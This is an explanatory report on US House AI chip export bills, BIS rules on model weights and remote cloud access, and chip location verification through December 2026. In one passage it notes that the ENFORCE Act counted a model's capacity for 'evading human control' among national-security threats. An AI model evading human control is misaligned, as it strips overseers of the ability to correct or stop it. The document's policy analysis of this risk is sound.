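# The House Foreign Affairs Committee's record on AI chip export legislation

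## The committee, the export control law and the path of a bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee writes US House legislation on foreign relations and export controls, the rules on which American goods and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired it in 2023 and 2024, and Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, has chaired it since 2025. The main bills on AI exports that House members introduced between 2023 and 2025 (the ENFORCE Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act) all went to this committee. A 2018 law already gives the executive branch most of the power over exports, which heavily affects what the committee can achieve with such bills.

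### Export controls and what the executive can do alone

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government permit, called an export licence, before sending an item abroad, or a ban on sending it. AI chips fall under the controls on "dual-use" items, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the dual-use rules and handles the licences. The State Department handles most weapons exports under a different statute.

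BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and in ECRA Congress delegated a broad part of that power to the president, on whose behalf BIS issues regulations. BIS keeps a control list that gives each item a classification number and a reason for control. It can add items to the list, change the technical thresholds, and restrict unlisted items because of their buyer or intended use. It also sets the default answer to licence applications for a given item and country. In January 2026, BIS published a rule that moved the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, from a "presumption of denial" for China to case-by-case review (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Congress did not vote on the change, and the law did not require it to.

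The executive branch also decides individual licence applications, and Congress has no role in the process Fergusson and colleagues describe. Commerce has nine days from registering an application to decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disputes go through three interagency bodies, the highest made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president.

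Earlier export control statutes had expiry dates, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew them in time. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months, presidents ran the whole dual-use system on emergency powers. ECRA has no expiry date, so presidents no longer need emergency powers to keep the controls going, but they also never have to come back to Congress for renewal. If Congress dislikes how BIS uses its power, it has to pass a new law, normally with the signature of the president whose policy it wants to change.

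AI chips are the processors, mostly of American design, on which developers train and run AI models. The case for controlling them rests on the military and intelligence uses of those models and on the scarcity of the chips. Khawam notes that American firms dominate the design of advanced chips, that partners such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them, and that American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply the manufacturing equipment. Chinese manufacturers cannot produce such chips in the quantity that China's AI developers want, so a US refusal to allow exports is hard to work around.

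Since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider whether a buyer could get a comparable item elsewhere, because controlling a freely available product reduces American firms' sales without denying the buyer anything. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a version of this argument for chips. He argued that strict controls hand the Chinese market to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and that the United States keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American hardware. Much depends on how fast Chinese suppliers catch up. In March 2026 Khawam judged Huawei's chips still well behind Nvidia's in both performance and scale of manufacture, which favours the controls for now but does not show how they will affect Huawei's incentives over ten years.

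### Foreign Affairs in the House, Banking in the Senate

The *Rules of the House of Representatives* list "Export controls" among the subjects of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The subject belonged to the House's banking committee until January 1975, when a general reform of the committees moved it. The Senate made no such change, and the *Standing Rules of the Senate* still give export controls to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The closest subject on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list is nuclear transfer policy.

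The history of export controls probably explains why banking committees handle a security matter. Just after the Second World War, according to Fergusson and colleagues, Congress kept the controls mainly to stop foreign demand from pushing up prices at home. The security rationale came with the Cold War.

The practical result is that a chip bill has no natural counterpart committee waiting for it. Foreign policy specialists write it in the House, and it then goes to senators whose main business is banks, housing and money. The chairman of Senate Foreign Relations may like the bill very much and still have no formal say over it. (The House committee's own description of its remit, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jurisdiction* page, still refers to the Export Administration Act, which ECRA repealed. Nothing hangs on this, since the House rules assign the subject and not a particular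 statute.)

### From introduction to signature

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The Speaker then refers it to a committee by subject. House rules define these subjects broadly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* notes that more than one committee may claim parts of the same bill. In that case the Speaker normally names one of them the primary committee.

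The next stage is the markup, the meeting at which committee members debate a bill, amend it and vote on it. Under the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025), the chairman decides what business each meeting takes up. Members ordinarily get a week's notice of a markup and the agenda 48 hours ahead. A majority of the committee must be physically present to report a bill (approve it and send it to the full House), and nobody may vote by proxy. A majority of members can ask for a meeting the chairman has not called, but the minority party cannot reach that number without votes from the chairman's party. So a bill the chairman does not want will usually stall without a vote.

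A reported bill has no right to a floor vote either. The committee chairman and the majority party's leaders work out whether and when to bring it up, most often under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote of those voting to pass the bill. The leaders can also use this procedure for a bill that the committee never reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* (2025) counted 681 measures considered this way in the Congress of 2023–2024, about two-thirds of everything the House took up. Debate on them averaged around 12 minutes. Contested bills can take a slower route, in which the Rules Committee drafts a "special rule" setting the terms of debate and the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

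Passage under suspension shows that a bill has broad support, but much less about how badly anyone wants it. In 2023–2024 the House passed 536 of the 545 House bills that its leaders first brought up this way, largely because they choose bills that will clear the threshold. The Senate passed 172 of the 545, so most of the bills that failed did so there. The president signed 261 suspension measures in all, of which 89 had started in the Senate. That leaves 172 House bills, so it appears that every one that passed the Senate became law. The one-in-three figure is not a good estimate of a chip bill's odds, since the total includes a great many minor measures, such as those naming federal buildings.

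In the Senate, a House-passed chip bill ordinarily goes to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, does not have to schedule it. If the bill clears the committee, the Senate can pass it by unanimous consent, which is quick but which a single senator can block, or through regular debate, which takes floor time and may need 60 votes to end. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought a chip bill that the House passed in January 2026 was not politically important enough for regular debate, and saw unanimous consent as the plausible route. If both chambers pass the same text, it goes to the president, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

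All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Unfinished bills lapse when it ends, whatever stage they have reached. To revive one, a sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, so in early December 2026 a standalone bill had about a month left.

### The defence bill as a way round

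The usual way around these obstacles is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that sets policy for the Defense Department and authorises its spending. Congress passes it every year, and fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the bill's process. Members of other committees therefore try to put their own legislation into it. ECRA itself became law as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2019, according to Hogan Lovells' *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime* (2018).

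A measure needs approval at several stages to get into the annual defense authorization bill. The House Armed Services Committee, which drafts the House version, typically refuses to consider an amendment on another committee's subject unless that committee's chairman sends a letter waiving the right to review it. For export controls, that is the chairman of Foreign Affairs. When the bill reaches the House floor, the Rules Committee decides which further amendments members may offer. The Senate writes its own version, and negotiators, mostly from the two Armed Services committees, then agree on a single text. Party leaders can influence that text, and in practice so can the chairmen of committees whose subjects it covers.

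The events of December 2026 show how much one chairman can matter. On 3 December, Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip export bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add three such bills to the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval outstanding. Faisal's article is a secondary account that draws on Bloomberg, and the final text was still to come on 4 December.

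Neither chamber can amend a conference report, the usual form of the negotiators' agreement. A senator who objects to a chip provision therefore has to vote against the entire defence bill, and a president who objects has to veto it. That is the main attraction of putting a chip provision in the defence bill. But negotiators can also drop a provision without a separate vote. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China, passed the Senate but, by Khawam's account, was dropped from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Such a removal can leave little public record. A second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on how to read the bill, notes that the negotiators' explanatory statement has a section for "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted".

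A chip bill can therefore end up in one of several positions, which news coverage tends to confuse. A bill *became law* if the president signed its text or Congress overrode a veto, even when the text passed as part of another bill and the original never advanced. It *passed the House only* if the House approved it and the Senate did not. It was *reported but given no floor vote* if the committee voted to send it to the full House, but the House did not vote on it. It is *attached to the defence bill* if its text is in a version of that bill that is not yet law. This last label needs a date because negotiators can still remove the text.

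### Giving BIS a power or giving it an order

Some export control bills only expand BIS's authority, while others dictate how it must act. In a summary from McCaul's chairmanship, the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the ENFORCE Act as allowing BIS to control certain AI systems "without requiring BIS to do so", and presented that flexibility as an advantage. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in the version the committee approved in January 2026, would require BIS to refuse any licence to send the most advanced chips to China, with no waiver.

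Congress has sometimes left export control decisions to the executive and sometimes made them itself. ECRA mainly gives the executive power, though it also orders it to set up a process for identifying emerging technologies that need controls. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, Congress was worried about technology reaching China, so it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and removed them from the Commerce Department's control. Some bills fall in between, leaving the decision with BIS but requiring it to notify Congress first, so that members have time to attempt a joint resolution of disapproval.

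An empowering bill takes nothing from the president, so the White House has little reason to fight it. The bigger risk is that Congress neglects it. Baker McKenzie, for example, doubted that the Senate would find time for one such bill. Binding bills draw active opposition because they remove a choice the president may want to keep, perhaps to trade with Beijing, and because they can close a market to chipmakers entirely. Khawam reports that when a social media post called the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority, Sacks shared it with the comment "Correct." Empowering bills are easier to pass, but they may change nothing, since BIS can leave the new power unused.

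## Bills to extend controls to AI models and cloud access

Controls on AI chips leave a Chinese company at least two ways to benefit from the chips without importing any. It can obtain a model that an American company trained on them, or rent time on chips in a third country. In the spring of 2024, House members introduced the ENFORCE Act to cover models and the Remote Access Security Act to cover rented chips. Both bills would have expanded BIS's authority without requiring it to act. By 4 December 2026, neither had become law, and BIS had written its own rules on both subjects.

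### The ENFORCE Act

McCaul introduced H.R. 8315, the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), on 8 May 2024. The bill lists one other Republican sponsor, John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. At the markup two weeks later, McCaul said that BIS could stop shipments of advanced chips but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). On this view, an American company could sell its best model to a Chinese buyer without applying for a licence.

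The bill defined a "covered" AI system as one that shows, or could foreseeably be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its examples were making weapons of mass destruction much easier to build or use, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading human control. Adding safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

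The bill would have let BIS require a licence to export such systems and restrict Americans' activities even when they exported nothing. In its summary of the bill, the committee gave the example of requiring top American labs to carry out security checks before collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military. The second power was probably the larger addition. ECRA already allows controls on the activities of "U.S. persons", but only for a short list of subjects such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. An American engineer who joins a lab in Beijing and works from general knowledge may never export a controlled item, so a licence requirement for models would do little in that case.

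The committee approved the bill on 22 May 2024 by 43 votes to 3. McCaul cited an industry poll in which 64 per cent of respondents supported its main provisions, but he did not name the pollster or give the questions. House leaders never brought the bill to the floor, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. A similar margin in the full House would easily have met the two-thirds threshold for suspension of the rules, so weak support in the committee cannot explain why the bill never reached the floor. It is unclear whether anyone has reintroduced it. The remote access bill that the House passed in 2026 contains none of the earlier bill's provisions on AI models.

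A licence requirement was difficult to apply to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for public download and cannot know who will download them. It could hardly apply for a licence for each recipient, so a licence requirement would in practice forbid publication. McCaul answered that BIS could write controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models". But he was predicting how BIS would act. The committee's summary mentions no exemption for open models, and the definition of a covered system did not depend on how the developer distributed it.

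A less conspicuous clause of the ENFORCE Act made the worry more reasonable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for most sanctions, doesn't let them ban trade in "informational materials" unless the materials are controlled under an export statute that Congress has since repealed. The clause would have tied this exception to ECRA instead. The summary describes the change as an update to an outdated reference, which it was, but it could also have weakened a legal defence for people who publish model weights if BIS had chosen to control those weights.

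### The AI diffusion rule

Less than eight months after the markup, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without the bill to control exports of some AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025 and usually called the AI diffusion rule, added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to the export control list. The new entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, more than developers had used for almost any model at the time, and excluded open-weight models. The rest of the rule set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with terms that varied by country group.

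BIS relied on ECRA as it stood, treating model weights as a kind of technology, which the statute already covers. That undercuts the strongest version of the committee's case, that BIS would have "no way" to respond to the sale of a dangerous model to China. McCaul's own wording holds up better, because BIS could have the authority without the statute making it clear. The ENFORCE Act would have stated the authority explicitly and made a court challenge less likely to succeed.

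No court had to decide the point. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). The rule stayed on the books until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, and put no new control on weights in its place. By its own reading, the executive had enough authority to control models, but the new president did not want to use it. The ENFORCE Act would not have changed that, since it left the decision with BIS. When BIS did control models, it left open ones alone, which suggests, as far as one rule can show, that McCaul was right about them.

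### Why renting a chip was not an export

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou wants a thousand Blackwell chips. Buying them for a site in China requires an export licence. So does buying them through a subsidiary in Malaysia, because since November 2023 the requirement has applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian data centre company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the developer, which could log in from Hangzhou, upload its data and code, and download a trained model.

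Under BIS's reading of the law, the only export here was the shipment to Malaysia. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations do not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A cloud customer uses the chip but receives neither the chip nor the technology for making one. That distinction was sensible in 2009, when no controls on AI chips existed, but it made much less sense once the controls were meant to deny China the computing power itself. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican on the committee, argued in the House debate that if the law stops China from buying a chip, it should also stop China from renting one.

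### The Remote Access Security Act

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the bill. The House passed a first version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate when that Congress ended. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the second version, H.R. 2683, by 51 votes to 0. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. By early December, its best chance of becoming law was through similar language under discussion in the talks on the 2027 defence bill.

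Most of H.R. 2683 consists of small insertions. ECRA lets the government control exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). The bill adds "remote access" to that list throughout the statute, including the sections on licensing, penalties and enforcement. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) prints the definition, which has several parts:

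- a foreign person uses an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the person does so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The Secretary would also have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed of any planned rules on remote access, including the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the rules.

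Two of the bill's supporters described it inaccurately on the floor. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said that it defined remote access as access by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text lists no countries and applies to any "foreign person". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that it "demands that the administration act", but it only permits action. Much of Amo's speech attacked President Trump for dropping the diffusion rule, which Amo credited with an attempt to limit remote access. Democrats could therefore vote for the bill as a rebuke to Trump even though it gives the president more power, and this may help explain the lopsided vote.

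The words "reckless, or negligent" in the bill's definition are a problem for cloud companies, which often sell through resellers and may not know who the final user is or what that user is computing. They could fear penalties for failing to find out. The bill says that the definition does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a criminal conviction, but it gives no similar assurance about civil penalties, which BIS can already impose for export violations without proving intent. A provider's risk would therefore depend largely on how BIS wrote the rules, particularly on which checks would protect a provider deceived by a customer.

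Beyond chips, the bill covers every item subject to ECRA, including software. Wiley Rein notes that BIS has historically held that a company exports nothing when it hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it without downloading it. The bill would let BIS reverse that position, which would matter even to firms that don't sell chips. Supporters can answer that ordinary business software should be unaffected because the Secretary must first find a serious risk. The worry that controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei applies to rented chips as well as exported ones.

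### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its own remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. It leaves the 2009 opinion largely in place and does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

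"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. The measure is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a small cluster for a company that trains leading models. An operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting work among linked sites that share the load. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

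If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese developer, the rule treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. BIS can draw on ECRA's existing definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use within a foreign country. It is less clear that data centres already serving such customers have changed how they use the chips. They must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to later shipments, over which BIS clearly has authority. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements "significant but contestable".

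BIS cited ECRA as its authority for the rule, including for skipping the usual public notice and comment before it took effect, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". So the government did not need the Remote Access Security Act to act against the Malaysian data centre in the example above. A court could still disagree about parts of the rule, especially those on changes of use, but ECRA shields BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for judicial review. A clearer statute would therefore matter less in practice than the sponsors implied when they said the law did not cover remote access.

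The bill would still let BIS require a licence for remote access itself. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is using chips that never left the United States, so there appears to be no export, re-export or foreign transfer to which the rule could apply. The bill would also let BIS control rentals below the rule's threshold, rentals by foreign individuals, and remote use of controlled items other than AI chips. It would allow penalties against whoever provides unauthorised access, without having to find a shipment or transfer that broke the rules.

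The rule also covers much that the bill does not. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can use an exception that carries reporting duties. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show that advanced chips made for them abroad are not AI chips. Most importantly, the rule already binds companies, whereas the bill would not require any new licences until BIS wrote another regulation, even if the Senate passed it tomorrow.

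### Whether the bill prompted the rule

There is little direct evidence that Congress pushed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) into acting, although the House passed its bill in January 2026 and the BIS rule came in November. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and does not mention the bill. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), in which Moolenaar, the committee's chair, welcomes the rule, does not mention the bill either.

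Press coverage linked the rule to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had stepped down as the company's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his ties to an associate at Megaspeed, a data centre company. According to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more cautiously said the rule followed "increased scrutiny" of chip exports.

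But officials had started before the scandal broke. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described a small group in the administration working on the rule in August 2026, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said industry might see a draft as early as September. The scandal can therefore explain the rule's timing, and perhaps the haste, but not its origin. When officials were finishing the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested it could help the department answer its critics.

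Some of those critics were in Congress. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as coming amid expected "intense congressional oversight", and two House votes in under two years had kept attention on the loophole. The bill may well have added to that pressure, but it is much harder to argue that the rule would not exist without it. The Biden administration had already tried to restrict remote access in the diffusion rule, and the Trump administration had promised a replacement when it dropped that rule in May 2025, eight months before the House voted on H.R. 2683.

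## Bills to track chips and limit sales to China

The ENFORCE Act and the Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS new powers without requiring it to use them. Two bills from 2025 would require action. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, would have to make exporters equip AI chips with a way to check their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban or delay sales of the best chips to China. Both bills cleared the committee by the end of March 2026 with almost no opposition. As of 4 December 2026, neither was law, and their passage depended on the annual defence bill.

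### How a chip can show where it is

An export licence is issued for a specific destination, but BIS has few ways to find out whether a chip stays there after it leaves the United States. A smuggler can buy servers through a company in Malaysia and then ship them on to China.

The simplest form of location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and signals in optical fibre about 200 km. If the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away and more likely within 500 km, which rules out China. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it look closer.

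The method has some weaknesses. A slow network can make a chip fail the test even when it is where it should be. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can respond from Malaysia while the chip is in Shenzhen. A disconnected chip doesn't respond, though that at least gives an inspector a reason to visit. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a developer in Hangzhou is renting it.

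### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 3447, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) linked the bill to reports, including some by Reuters, that export-controlled chips were still reaching China.

The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on controlled AI chips. The requirement covered exports to any foreign country, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips already abroad were exempt unless they were re-exported or transferred. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location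 and current user. Verification could use any software, firmware, hardware or physical method that was feasible when the bill became law.

Commerce would also have a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how a smuggled chip works. If the department found any of these appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study.

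Nvidia campaigned against this kind of measure, arguing publicly in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American hardware. This objection applies more to the mechanisms Commerce would study than to the location requirement. Changing how a smuggled chip works could well mean disabling it remotely, whereas a location check doesn't let anyone control the chip. Still, the check needs keys and code that an attacker could probe. The location requirement would have taken effect without a study of new vulnerabilities, which the bill required only for the later mechanisms.

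Later drafts were slower and more cautious. Huizenga's draft amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) doubled the time allowed for location verification to about a year. The committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A Bloomberg Government story from the same day reports a voice vote, which may refer to another step in the markup. The bill still mandated location verification and reporting, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026). In June, Huizenga filed a version for the next defence bill, as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives). Under this version, Commerce would first assess which mechanisms can reliably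 verify what has happened to a chip. It would begin the assessment on the day of enactment and consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the public. By December, in Faisal's account, the bill would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring".

Putting the study first addresses part of Nvidia's objection and lowers the risk of rushing to require something that doesn't work. But it also makes it easier for an unwilling department to delay. Allowing inventory monitoring as an alternative could matter even more, since exporters might be able to account for their chips without a way to verify the location of each one.

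Events helped the bill advance. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that, a week before the committee voted, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Asianet Newsable also mentions a report on the use of Nvidia chips by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The Super Micro case is the better argument for the bill because it involves alleged diversion, which a location check can reveal. A Chinese developer may have Nvidia chips lawfully, since Nvidia has long sold less advanced models in China.

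Huizenga also linked the bill to White House policy, saying it "directly supports" President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had recommended exploring location verification. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast said that if the country is to export advanced chips, "we need confidence" that the Chinese military will not get them. The bill as introduced also required Commerce's annual reports to Congress to include any recommendations it had for loosening export rules on chips with adequate security.

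Nvidia's position had shifted by the end of 2026. On 30 November, Faisal reports, the company announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Both can be true, because a seller can follow every rule at the point of sale and not know where its servers go next. The software requirement covers only some of Nvidia's customers and Nvidia can change it, whereas a statute would also bind other chipmakers.

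### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds.

BIS's January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review of chip sales to China. It covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's main Blackwell chips. Applicants had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

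Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. A law restricting H200 sales would therefore have cost Nvidia less then than a year earlier.

### Three versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast and six other Republicans introduced H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), ten days after Trump's announcement. It covered exports to companies located or headquartered in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

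The bill defined the chips it covered by processing power or by memory bandwidth (how quickly a chip moves data in and out of memory). The bandwidth test matters because Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, with low processing power but fast memory. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) put the bill's threshold at the level of the H20. The bill exempted chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. At the markup, Mast said the bill was "not about kids playing Halo on their televisions" but about "the future of military warfare", as ArcaMax reported.

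This first version had the harshest terms. It cancelled every existing licence for the covered chips and ordered BIS to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy on chip exports. After that, each licence would go through a 30-day congressional review. But the bill set no deadline for the strategy and no standard for judging it, so an administration that wanted to sell chips could have ended the ban fairly quickly by sending Congress one.

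The bill would also have loosened some controls by letting "trusted" American companies send chips to most of the world without the usual licences if they kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and limit ownership by investors from the listed countries to 10 per cent. The exemption would have helped large American cloud companies build data centres abroad.

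The committee rewrote the bill on 21 January 2026 and approved it by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The new version prohibited sales of Blackwell-class chips for two years. The administration could have ended the first version's ban by submitting a document, but the new ban had a fixed length. It was also narrower, since it left the H200 to licensing and review. According to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), Democrats including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, supported the bill after the committee added the two-year ban. Meeks had introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban H200 sales as well, but it never got a markup.

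Mast said the rewrite drew partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. Agencies routinely help draft bills they do not support, so this is weak evidence of White House approval.

According to Faisal, the version under negotiation for the defence bill in December 2026 shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months and kept a 30-day window for Congress to block licences for other advanced chips. It also included Senator Dave McCormick's language on remote access. If the ban took effect on enactment in December 2026, a two-year ban would last almost until Trump leaves office in January 2029, while an 18-month ban would end in June 2028, leaving his administration about seven months to license Blackwell sales.

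### One licence through the 30-day review

Suppose BIS wants to let Nvidia sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. Under the bill as introduced, BIS would first send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, with the quantity, the buyer and the licence conditions. It would have to certify three things:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
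- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans, and there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand;
- the sale will not erode the US lead over China in total computing power.

BIS would also have to provide the analysis behind each certification. The tests are demanding, and the supply test would be hard to meet honestly during a chip shortage. But the administration would be certifying its own decision, and the bill assigned no outside body to check it.

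The 30 days begin when the committees receive the certification. If Congress does nothing, BIS can issue the licence when they end, so Tom's Hardware overstated the requirement when it described exports under the bill as needing approval from Congress.

To stop the sale, Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days. After passing both chambers, the resolution would still go to the president, whose administration has just approved the sale. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

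The timing also makes it harder for Congress to block a licence. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If both chambers passed the resolution on day 22, the president could wait until the window closed and then veto it, and BIS could issue the licence before any override vote. To leave time for an override, Congress would have to pass the resolution by about day 18. Under a fast Senate procedure that the bill borrows from arms sales law, a senator could force the resolution out of committee after ten days. The House has no matching provision. The resolution gets priority there only after the committee reports it, so a chairman who sides with the president could stop it by not scheduling a vote.

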